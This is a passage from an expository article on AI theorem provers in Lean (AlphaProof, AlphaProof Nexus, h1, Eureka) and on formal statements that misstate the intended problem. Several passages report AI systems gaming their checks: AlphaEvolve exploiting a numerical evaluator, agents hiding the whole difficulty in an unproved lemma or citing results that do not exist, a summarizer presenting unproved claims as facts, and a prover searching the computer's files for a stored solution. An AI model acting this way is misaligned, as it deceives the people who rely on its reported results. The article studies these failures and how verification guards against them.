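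The penalty does not remove every useless step. In the discussion of *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), which announced the 2024 Olympiad solutions to the Lean community, Floris van Doorn noticed that one proof begins with an induction on the number 12. The base case contains the whole substantive argument, and the induction step is trivial. Under the minimum rule, such a detour is penalized only for the tactic that starts it, because the trivial branch is shorter than the other. AlphaProof also stops searching at its first proof instead of looking for a shorter one.

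### The network and the search tree

A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes the tactics. Its encoder reads the proof state, and two components use the encoder's output. The policy generates six candidate tactics at a time, and the value function estimates the return, or how many steps are left.

These outputs guide a search through a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose branches are tactics. Each round of the search, called a simulation, has three steps:

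1. Starting from the original statement, the search follows promising tactics down to a state it has not yet explored.
2. The policy proposes tactics for that state and Lean tries them. The search discards the ones that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.
3. The value function's estimate for the state updates the estimates along the path that led to it.

In the first step, the search chooses the tactic $a$ in state $s$ with the highest value of

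$$\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1} + c(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

Here $V(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the return, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives the tactic, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c(s)$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours tactics that seem to lead to short proofs. With the published setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 1 for a tactic that finishes the goal and about 0.90 for one that begins an 11-step proof. The second term favours tactics the search has seldom tried. With $\tau = 200$, the policy's factor in this term is about 0.98 even for a tactic with a probability of 1%. The policy's ranking of tactics therefore has very little effect on the search, which it influences mainly by proposing them.

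In most states one successful tactic is enough, so the state is an OR node in the search tree. When a tactic splits the goal into subgoals, every subgoal needs a proof, so the split creates an AND node. At an AND node, the search favours the unproven subgoal that looks hardest, because proving the others is no use if that one fails. It passes the minimum of the subgoals' estimates back up the tree, as the reward rule requires.

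The value function is a judged score, but it only directs the search, so its mistakes cannot make Lean accept a faulty proof.

### Temporary axioms and the final check

To test a single tactic, Lean has to check part of a proof before the rest exists. AlphaProof's software temporarily closes the other goals with an axiom called `internalSorry`, which works like `sorry`. It uses another axiom, `internal_true_if_false`, to switch from proving a statement to disproving it. For any statement α, this axiom provides

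```
(α → False) → α
```

Under this axiom, a refutation of α counts as a proof of α, so the same search can look for both proofs and disproofs. But the axiom is contradictory. If α is `False`, the part in brackets is "False implies False", which is true, so the axiom yields a proof of `False`, from which anything can be proved.

A system trained on millions of attempts might well find such a shortcut if it were available. Hubert and colleagues made both axioms private, which limits where a proof can refer to them, and rejected any tactic whose result contained `sorry`. Every finished proof or disproof then went through a separate check, in which the standard Lean program ran a file containing the complete statement and the proof. A custom command confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms, so a disproof that needed the temporary axioms would fail.

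The check applies to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib, because a proof written in tactics can fail when the tactics change, even though the theorem is still true. When Timothy Chow tried to run one of the published proofs in November 2025, Lean reported an error, apparently because the tactic `field_simp` had changed since AlphaProof used it. Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, explained where to find the original versions.

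### Learning from its own proofs

The developers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics. They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, each a proof state and the tactic a human author had used there. The fine-tuning took only about 10 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

The main reinforcement-learning stage took about 80,000 TPU days. It repeats the following loop:

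1. A program called the matchmaker picks a formal statement and decides at random, with equal chances, whether the agent should try to prove or disprove it.
2. The agent searches until it succeeds or uses up its budget, which starts at 250 simulations and rises after failures to a maximum of 16,000.
3. If Lean verifies the result, the system adds the states and tactics of the proof to its training data. It discards failed attempts.
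4. The network trains on a mixture of 90% its own successes and 10% Mathlib pairs, and the updated network makes the next attempts.

In AlphaProof, as in an evolutionary search, successful candidates shape later ones. AlphaProof uses them mainly to update its network's parameters, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve include them in the next prompt.

The matchmaker concentrates on statements that are new or that the agent solves only some of the time. In the settings Hubert and colleagues list, a statement the agent repeatedly fails to settle gets a tenth of the normal weight, one it has proved 12 times in a row gets a thousandth, and one it has disproved gets none.

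By the end of training, only a fraction of the training statements remained undecided. The network also guided the search better. It solved about 30% of historical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more simulations.

### Eighty translations for each problem

A prover needs many different statements to practise on, and people have written relatively few in Lean. So Hubert and colleagues gathered about 1 million problems in ordinary language and used an AI translator to turn them into about 80 million formal statements. They sampled several translations of each problem and translated the problems again as the translator improved. For problems that required an answer, they gave the translator plausible answers to include. The translation took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the main training stage.

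The translator was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had written in Lean, about 50 of them with detailed explanations of the translation. Gemini wrote explanations for the others, which brought the set to roughly 7,000 examples. The translator then made new attempts at problems that experts had already translated, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each attempt equivalent to the expert's translation. Attempts that were proved equivalent joined the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

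Limiting AlphaProof's computing power probably kept it from proving two unrelated hard theorems separately and then passing them as equivalent. The limit would have helped little with easy theorems, which even a weak prover can prove.

AlphaProof could use such a large and imperfect collection mainly because each formal statement gives it something to prove or disprove, "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem", as Hubert and colleagues put it. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows 0 would be a reasonable training problem, because it is false and the agent could learn to refute it by trying small numbers. The statement about fourth powers, which four zeros satisfy, would give the agent practice in proving existence by producing an example. The matchmaker would then drop the first statement once it was disproved, and would almost never return to the second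 once the agent could prove it every time.

Training requires only that an accepted proof proves the statement attached to it. Lean can check this without reference to the intended claim, so a proof of a misstated problem is still a correct example of which tactic works in which state. If a judge assigned the reward instead and accepted a wrong argument, the network would learn to produce more arguments like it, even if the problem was stated faithfully.

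Misstatements can still harm training, because time spent on trivial statements is mostly wasted, and a collection full of distorted problems would give practice in the wrong kind of mathematics. The developers' work to improve the translator suggests that they cared about this. "There are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations," Hubert told Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind’s latest*. But the evidence for training on unfaithful statements is indirect, because AlphaProof improved while training on a mixture of faithful and unfaithful statements, and no parallel run used faithful statements alone.

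### How often the translator was right

Before the 2024 Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues tested the translator on 50 past Olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It produced one final translation of each problem through a procedure that included majority voting, syntax checks and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove candidate translations. A panel of about three Lean experts judged 60% of the Olympiad translations and 64% of the Putnam translations correct.

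Accuracy on the Olympiad problems varied greatly by subject. It was 81.3% in algebra (13 of 16 problems), 76.9% in number theory (10 of 13) and 33.3% in combinatorics (7 of 21). The overall figure of 60% comes from only 50 problems, so it has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It is also not an estimate of accuracy on the 80 million training statements, which came from a wider range of problems and from several versions of the translator.

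Errors at this rate would be unacceptable in announced results, because readers assume an announced result is about the intended claim. Trivialized statements would also be overrepresented in results on hard problems, since they are the easiest to prove. All of these proofs would still be valid training examples.

### Longer search and practice on variants

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems with human-written formal statements. The miniF2F set comes from high-school competitions, the formal-imo set contains 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads, and the Putnam test set contains 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990. Some of these statements were still unfaithful to the original problems. In miniF2F, the developers found some that were false and some whose hypotheses contradicted each other, which makes any conclusion provable. They corrected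 these before the test and also reported several errors in the Putnam set.

| Computing budget per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The strongest earlier system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 88.9% of miniF2F and 5.3% of the Putnam test set. The miniF2F figures are not strictly comparable because AlphaProof used the corrected version. Newer systems have since scored higher than AlphaProof.

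Increasing the computing budget 360-fold, from 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours, adds about 11 percentage points on each of the two harder sets. The largest budget in the table is another 1,000 times greater and adds a further 15 to 17 points. It is used for test-time reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

To create the variants, Gemini receives examples from 791 pairs of a problem and a variant, then writes simplifications, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems in Lean. Another program systematically alters the hypotheses and goals. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. This evolutionary search produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on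 the variants and the target together.

Text similarity is a crude score, since a small edit can make a hard problem trivial. This does little harm because the variants are only for practice. The target problem stays the same and counts as solved only when Lean verifies a proof of it.

Even with the largest budget, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The translator's accuracy followed a similar pattern. Poor translations may have given AlphaProof less useful practice in combinatorics, or combinatorics problems may be harder both to translate and to prove.

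### The 2024 Olympiad

The six Olympiad problems could not have been in the training data, because Hubert and colleagues stopped the main training and fixed all the system's settings before the organizers released them. Experts then wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, the mathematicians who had agreed to judge the solutions, had indicated that they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, the AI translator successfully translated problems 1, 2 and 6.

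Problem 5, in combinatorics, was hard even for the experts to state formally, and their attempts failed throughout the first day. Myers wrote his own formal version. In the discussion Wieser had opened, he warned that it would be easy to make a mistake in this statement without also formalizing a solution. He later completed a formal solution and found no mistakes in his statement.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, asks for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that

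$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$ for every positive whole number $n$, where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. The formal version stated that the set of all such $\alpha$ equals a blank, and the system had to fill the blank and prove the resulting equation. According to Wieser, the developers added safeguards against an answer that would change the type of the equation.

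Restricting the answer's type does not exclude every useless answer. Filling the blank with "the set of all $\alpha$ with this property" has the right type and makes the equation trivially true, but would earn no marks at the Olympiad, so someone has to judge whether an expression counts as an answer. In this case Gemini proposed the answers and the human judges graded the final solutions. *The formal-imo benchmark*, as published, avoids the issue by including the correct answer in the statement, so a system tested on it only has to supply the proof.

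For each of the four problems that needed an answer, Gemini generated 500 candidates to try to include the right one, even if many others were wrong. The right answer was among the candidates in all four cases. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. Gemini could guess freely because a wrong answer produced a false formal statement, and Lean would never accept a proof of it.

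AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after training for two to three days on variants of each problem. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Mathlib lacked much of the material needed to state Olympiad geometry problems, so the developers gave problem 4 to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, which solved it in 19 seconds.

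Gowers and Myers awarded full marks for all four solutions. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, and AlphaProof accounted for 21 of those points. Human contestants have much less time, with two sessions of four and a half hours (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

### The missing comparison with a judged reward

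AlphaProof's results show that an exact reward can support a long training run in which a system learns mostly from its own output. The network trained for about 1 million steps, and it also improved on human-formalized problems it had not trained on.

No one yet knows whether a judged reward would have done worse with the same amount of computing. Hubert and colleagues' benchmark comparison gives little evidence on this, because the other systems in it also wrote formal proofs. A direct test would train two copies of the same network on the same problems with the same total computing, rewarding one according to whether Lean accepts its proofs and the other according to a model's grades. Experts would then grade both on new problems.

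The total computing power used matters here because setting up the exact reward took 100,000 TPU days of translation. A system that reads and writes ordinary language would not have needed that translation, and it could also have trained on subjects that Mathlib did not cover, including Olympiad geometry. But its judge would have used computing power on every attempt and would have made mistakes.

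A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked entirely in ordinary language, so a system can reach this level without using Lean to search for answers. The comparison with AlphaProof does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the models, training and problems all differed. Human graders could read the few proofs that Deep Think submitted, but they could not have graded AlphaProof's attempts on millions of training statements.

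## Search on open problems: AlphaProof Nexus and other agents

An exact check scores every unfinished proof 0, even a nearly complete one, so every candidate on an open problem may score 0 until the search succeeds. AlphaProof could still learn from such scores in training because it could already solve many of its practice problems. An evolutionary search on one hard theorem has no successes to build on, so it needs another way to identify which failed proofs are worth developing.

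### Scoring an unfinished proof

AlphaEvolve's numerical problems show how much a graded score helps. In one of them, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score that counts touching pairs stays the same while two cylinders move closer together, so the search gets no signal that it is making progress. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, faster, with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

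There is no obvious way to measure how close a partial proof is to completion, but several signals can serve as proxies. Lean reports whether a file compiles and where it fails. A program can count the subgoals that have proofs, or the `sorry` placeholders that remain. A language model can read the partial proof and rate how promising it looks.

The counts are exact, but they can be a poor guide to progress. Here is an outline of a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, where `Goldbach` stands for the formal statement:

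```
lemma main_step : Goldbach := by sorry
theorem target : Goldbach := main_step
```

A proof outline with only one placeholder left has achieved nothing if the missing lemma is the conjecture itself. Counting placeholders would still rank it above a nearly finished outline that reduces the conjecture to six routine calculations. A person or a program therefore has to judge how hard the gaps are.

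Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses a language model for that judgment and Lean to accept or reject proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the system and its results on several hundred open problems.

### A Lean file with editable regions

The user gives AlphaProof Nexus a Lean file containing the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The system calls such a file, and every partial proof that grows out of it, a sketch. Comments in the file mark the regions that the agent may edit. This abridged example is problem 125 from the Erdős list, with `A` and `B` standing for two sets that the real file defines in full:

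```
theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      default
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

Set `A` contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and `B` is the corresponding set in base 4. The problem asks whether the sums of a member of `A` and a member of `B` have positive lower density, which roughly means they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N once N is large. The agent may replace `default` with `True` or `False` and `sorry` with a proof. It may also add definitions and lemmas in another marked region, but it may not change the question.

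An editable value can be more than a yes or no. In a problem about an optimization algorithm, the team marked the algorithm's schedule of step sizes as editable. The agent searched for a schedule and a proof about it together, and found a new schedule with a faster guaranteed rate of convergence. As with the blanks in the Olympiad statements, a person still has to check that the chosen value actually answers the question.

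### The basic loop

The simplest of the four agents that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested runs several copies of one loop, which share no information:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, reads the sketch, reasons about it and edits it with a search-and-replace tool.
2. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns any errors, which guide the next edit.
3. When the model stops, a program called SafeVerify checks that the target theorem is unchanged and that the file contains no forbidden axioms. If the check fails, the agent goes back to the previous sketch.
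4. If the sketch still contains `sorry`, the model writes what it has learned as a comment in the file, and a new session starts from there.
5. The first copy to produce a complete, valid proof stops all the others.

Each copy of this agent continues from its latest valid sketch without scoring it, using the errors Lean reports and its own notes.

### The full agent

The full agent adds a shared population of sketches, as in AlphaEvolve, and can call AlphaProof to prove individual subgoals. Ten copies usually work at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

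1. A program selects a parent sketch from the population, along with two others for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code and plan and from AlphaProof's earlier results. At random, it may add an instruction such as to combine earlier ideas or to try something completely new.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro makes up to 90 edits and up to five calls to AlphaProof. For each subgoal, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
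4. A program checks that the sketch compiles and that the target theorem is unchanged, then sends the remaining gaps to AlphaProof. A shared record of earlier results saves it from attempting the same subgoal twice.
5. If no gaps remain, SafeVerify checks the whole proof. Otherwise the sketch joins the population, gaps included.

AlphaProof's answers about subgoals are exact. A disproof is especially useful because it shows that the current plan relies on something false. But proving a subgoal may not help prove the theorem, so the system also needs to judge the whole sketch.

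That judgment comes from Gemini 3.0 Flash, a cheaper model, which compares seven sketches at a time and ranks them. Its instructions favour a sound strategy with routine gaps over a dead end with no gaps, and they treat a gap that hides the main idea of the proof as a serious fault. A statistical model turns the rankings into a strength $\lambda_s$ for each sketch $s$, such that the chance of $s$ coming first in a comparison is its share of the total strength of the sketches compared. The system reports the average estimate $\bar\lambda_s$ on the scale that chess players know as Elo:

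$$\text{Elo}_s = 1200 + 400 \log_{10} \bar\lambda_s .$$

On this scale, a sketch rated 1520 should beat one rated 1480 about 56% of the time, so a 40-point lead indicates only a weak preference.

To choose a parent, the program keeps the 64 highest-rated sketches and rescales their ratings to a value $q$ between 0 and 1. It then selects the sketch with the highest value of

$$q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}{v+1},$$

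where $v$ is the number of times it has already chosen that sketch and $\sum_i V_i$ is the total for all 64. Suppose the total is 100. The top-rated sketch, chosen 19 times so far, scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A new sketch with $q = 0.3$ scores 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, so the program chooses it first. After two turns its score falls to about 0.97, and the favourite is ahead of it again. Every sketch in the top 64 therefore gets a few chances, even if the raters dislike it.

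### What a wrong rating costs

The system returns a proof $P$ of the target statement $S$ only if $F_S(P) = 1$, so a wrong rating, like an error in AlphaProof's value function, can waste computation but cannot get a false proof accepted. The agent pursues a hopeless plan when the raters overrate a sketch, and the search may miss a proof if they rank a useful sketch outside the top 64.

The raters probably did make mistakes. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the problems that the full agent failed to solve. Many of these sketches moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even though the agent had been instructed not to do this. Others relied on unproved lemmas that the agent described as established results but that did not exist in the literature. Ratings are relative, so some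 of these sketches may have ranked first only because the others were worse. Still, if a judge had decided which proofs to accept, some of them might have been announced as theorems.

### Results on Erdős problems and integer sequences

In early February 2026, the team ran the full agent on all 353 open Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of formalized research problems. Each problem had a limit of 3,000 sessions. The agent solved nine, or about 2.5%, and experts then confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

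The nine are formal statements rather than whole Erdős problems. They cover seven numbered problems, because two are parts of problem 12 and two are parts of problem 741. Two others are variants of problems 26 and 138. The second part of problem 12 implies the first, though the agent proved them separately, and a third part is still open. Both solved parts date from 1970. After the team shared the proofs, readers noticed that a small change to the original paper's construction would also have answered them.

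The variant of problem 138 has a proof short enough to follow here. The van der Waerden number $W(k)$ is the smallest $N$ such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to $N$ red and blue, some $k$ evenly spaced numbers have the same colour. The question was whether the gap between $W(k)$ and $W(k+1)$ grows without limit. The agent proved that it does, because $W(k+1) \geq W(k) + k$:

1. Start with a colouring of the first $W(k) - 1$ numbers that has no $k$ evenly spaced numbers of one colour.
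2. Add $k$ more numbers, one at a time. Colour each one red unless that would complete $k+1$ evenly spaced red numbers, in which case colour it blue.
3. This fails only if some new number $m$ would complete both a red sequence, with spacing $r$, and a blue one, with spacing $b$. Each sequence already has $k$ members, so it must include at least one of the added numbers, and both spacings are therefore less than $k$.
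4. Going back $b$ steps from $m$ along the red sequence leads to $m - rb$. Going back $r$ steps along the blue sequence leads to the same number, which would have to be both red and blue. The colouring therefore never fails.

The second set of problems came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which also records conjectures about its sequences. Gemini chose 500 from a collection of 2,649 open conjectures and translated them into Lean. A Lean upgrade later made eight of them unusable. Before working on a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. This check catches errors such as a definition that starts in the wrong place, but it cannot catch a mistake in the statement of the conjecture. Human reviewers therefore checked the agent's proofs and found that 44 of the 492 remaining conjectures were correctly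 formalized and newly proved.

A successful search on an Erdős problem typically cost a few hundred dollars. This figure excludes the cost of AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem, and the cost of searches on the 344 problems the agent failed to solve.

To see which parts of the full agent mattered, the team ran the simpler agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine. In the detailed comparison of six problems, the full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but cost about twice as much on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. A strong general model with feedback from Lean therefore accounts for most of the success. The comparison favours the full agent because it leaves out any problem that only the basic agent could have solved.

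### Adding Lean after the search

AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean throughout its search. Georgiev and colleagues, who worked on 67 problems, searched with numerical scores first and used Lean only once they had a result to prove. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of these problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

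The clearest case of the cheating that Georgiev and colleagues reported came from the first problem they tried. It asks how large the quantity

$$\min_{0 \leq t \leq 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx$$

can be for a function $f$ whose total size, $\int |f(x)|\,dx$, is 1. Mathematicians had already proved that it cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. A numerical method samples a function at a limited number of points, so a function with spikes in the right places can look much larger than it is. AlphaEvolve always ended up with some highly irregular function that exploited the method and received an impossibly high score. In hindsight, Georgiev and colleagues would have allowed only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems.

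Rounding is another weakness. For a problem that depended on where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. But approximate scores can lead to exact results. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The evaluator accepted a tiny total overlap between the spheres, and a separate mathematical argument showed that a configuration so close to valid could be adjusted into an exact one.

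Lean came in for the Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The team wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes $p$, in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo $p$. They combined three systems:

1. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that construct the sets, and the evaluator scored each program by the average size of its sets for many large primes.
2. Gemini Deep Think derived a formula for the size and a proof, in ordinary language, that it holds.
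3. The team compared the formula with the sizes of the sets for several primes.
4. AlphaProof translated one of the proofs into Lean.

In three dimensions, one construction gives a Kakeya set of at most

$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points whenever $p$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For $p = 5$, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. In four dimensions, where the translation into Lean failed, there was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. In five dimensions, the team again had to check the proof by hand.

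When the search comes first, it can use any suitable numerical score, but it may find a construction whose proof no system can then translate into a proof assistant's language.

Other researchers use Lean only after a search in ordinary language has produced a proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, Rethlas and Archon. Rethlas writes a proof in prose, and a second model checks it for errors and sends it back for revision until it finds none. Archon then writes the proof in Lean and fills in missing steps. With essentially no human help, they solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. The second model is a judge, so it can pass a faulty proof, but that proof never becomes a Lean proof unless Archon can repair it. The judge can also reject a correct proof, which then never reaches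 Lean. Unlike AlphaProof Nexus, Rethlas gets no feedback from Lean while it is looking for the argument.

### Simpler agents and nearly complete benchmarks

By late 2026, simple loops like the basic agent matched or outperformed most of the more elaborate systems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested one such loop with several general-purpose models. The model edits a Lean file, sees errors and open goals after each edit, and can search Mathlib. When it submits an unfinished or faulty proof, another model call summarizes the attempt, and the loop continues from the same file. The loop doesn't maintain a population of attempts or use a model to rank them.

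Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five of the Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in both:

| System | Solve rate | Mean cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic Nexus agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full Nexus agent | 76% | $317 |

These costs leave out failed searches. With those included, h1 spent $138. Problem 125 is an exception, because the full Nexus agent had solved it but Lean ran out of time on all 16 of h1's attempts. The full agent's extra components may therefore still help on the hardest problems, but one problem is weak evidence.

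Even h1 relies on some judgment, because the prover learns about the previous round from a model's summary. Moalla and colleagues saw the summarizing model present unproved claims as facts and support the prover's decision to give up, so they wrote instructions against both. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. The researchers also caught the proving model using its Lean tools to search the computer's files for a stored solution. There was none, but this shows that when the check prevents shortcuts in the proof, a model may look for them elsewhere.

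These systems can now prove almost all competition problems. PutnamBench contains 672 formal statements from the Putnam competition. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of them in a single run each and settled the last two with further attempts. The estimated average cost was $17.86 per problem. AlphaProof's best result was 56.1%, on a smaller set of Putnam problems.

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also reports proofs of 670 of 672 problems, at a far lower cost. Eureka is a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with freely available weights and no special training for Lean. At DeepSeek's list prices, the average cost was $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. Several other systems are reported to have proved all 672, most of them for $3.52 to $74 per problem.

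Eureka's first attempts proved 85.7% of the problems, and restarts from saved work raised this to 99.7%. These restarts use more compute but don't add wrong answers, unlike the repeated attempts that Stroebl and colleagues tested. Eureka checks every submission with Comparator, a program that confirms the statement is unchanged, rejects extra axioms and has Lean's kernel recheck the proof.

Open problems remain much harder. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it settled eight. These included another variant of problem 138, the statement that $W(k)$ grows faster than $2^k$, and the existence of a certain highly entangled quantum state of nine particles.

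### Misstated problems that the searches exposed

A search that can settle a formal statement sometimes reveals that the statement is wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues report several such cases and describe two from the Erdős list, problem 125 and the first part of problem 741. Both depended on the meaning of "density". The natural density of a set is the value that its share of the numbers from 1 to $N$ settles to as $N$ grows. Some sets have no natural density because the share never settles, but every set has an upper and a lower density, roughly the highest and lowest values that the share keeps approaching.

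Problem 741 concerns a set $A$ for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether $A$ can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. The first Lean version used natural density, and the agent disproved it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that Erdős had probably meant upper density. The team changed the statement, and the agent proved the new version. The same thing happened with Problem 125, except that the corrected version used lower density. In both cases Lean had accepted a valid argument about the wrong statement, and people recognized the mistake by asking what Erdős had meant.

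One problem came from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, and the agent solved a version about real-valued functions. When the team asked Green, he replied that he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved in Lean that it works.

A short disproof is a particularly useful warning that a problem may be misstated. Moalla and colleagues found several misstated problems in Formal Conjectures this way, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of spaces. Its formal statement lacked the hypothesis that any two different points lie in non-overlapping regions, which the correction added. A quick disproof of a famous conjecture prompts people to reread the statement because the result is hard to believe, but a quick proof may not alert them to a misstatement that made the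 problem trivial.

Eureka's benchmarks had similar faults in statements about computer programs. One task left out an assumption that its theorem needed, and Eureka refuted the theorem, along with nine other conditions that a program was supposed to meet. The ten refutations cost $0.26 in total. At that price, a project could try to refute every formal statement before spending money on proofs.

A failed refutation is much weaker evidence. Ganguly and colleagues spent up to an hour trying to refute each of the 96 statements that Eureka had failed to prove in a benchmark on random processes, and refuted two. The other 94 may be correct and hard to prove, as the researchers suggest. However, some could be misstated yet still true, and others could be false but take more than an hour to refute.

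## Measurements of how often formal statements match the intended claim

The misstated problems in Formal Conjectures were found because a search happened to settle them. Measuring how common such errors are requires comparing each formal statement in a set with the claim it is meant to express. Researchers have done this for textbook problems, competition solutions and student homework, mostly using language models as judges and in a few cases human experts.

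### Kinds of misstatement

A missing hypothesis often makes a statement false. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is uniformly continuous, which means roughly that there is a limit on how abruptly it can change. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a translation that left out the word "closed". The function $1/x$ on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is a counterexample to that version, because it climbs ever more steeply near 0. An added hypothesis makes a theorem cover fewer cases, so it may be easier to prove. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of a textbook's translation into Lean, describes a theorem whose Lean version assumes a bound on the size of a matrix that the book does not assume.

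Translations also drop part of a conclusion. One problem in George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis* (1925) is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number of units in exactly one way, using both pans of the scale. Igor Rivin (2026) reports in *From 67% to 97%* that Aristotle, an automated Lean prover from the company Harmonic, proved that there is a way but left out that there is only one. In the numerical analysis textbook, the Lean version of a claim about every $n$ covered only $n$ from 1 to 7, in seven separate theorems.

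Swapped quantifiers produce the trivial version of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Here is Mohammad and Sheikh's statement of that version, with a proof added:

```
theorem evt_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩
```

The last line takes any `y` and a proof `hy` that `y` is in `K`. It must then give a number `x`, a proof that `x` is in `K` and a proof that `f y ≤ f x`. It gives `y` itself, `hy`, and `le_rfl`, the library's lemma that any value is at most itself. In the faithful version, `∃ x ∈ K` comes before `∀ y ∈ K`, so the proof has to choose a single `x` that works for every `y` before any `y` is given, and it cannot use `y` as its `x`.

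The one-line proof never uses `hK`, `hne` or `hf`. It would work for any function on any set, including $f(x) = x$ on the whole real line, where it has no maximum. When a proof of a well-known theorem uses none of the hypotheses, that is a good reason to reread the statement.

Hypotheses that contradict each other make a theorem empty. This example is simplified from one in *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026):

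```
theorem power_step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The hypothesis `h` can never hold, because `x` is a natural number and no natural power of 3 equals 5. The statement is therefore vacuously true. If `x` were a real number, the left side of the conclusion would be 9 × 5 = 45 and the statement would be false.

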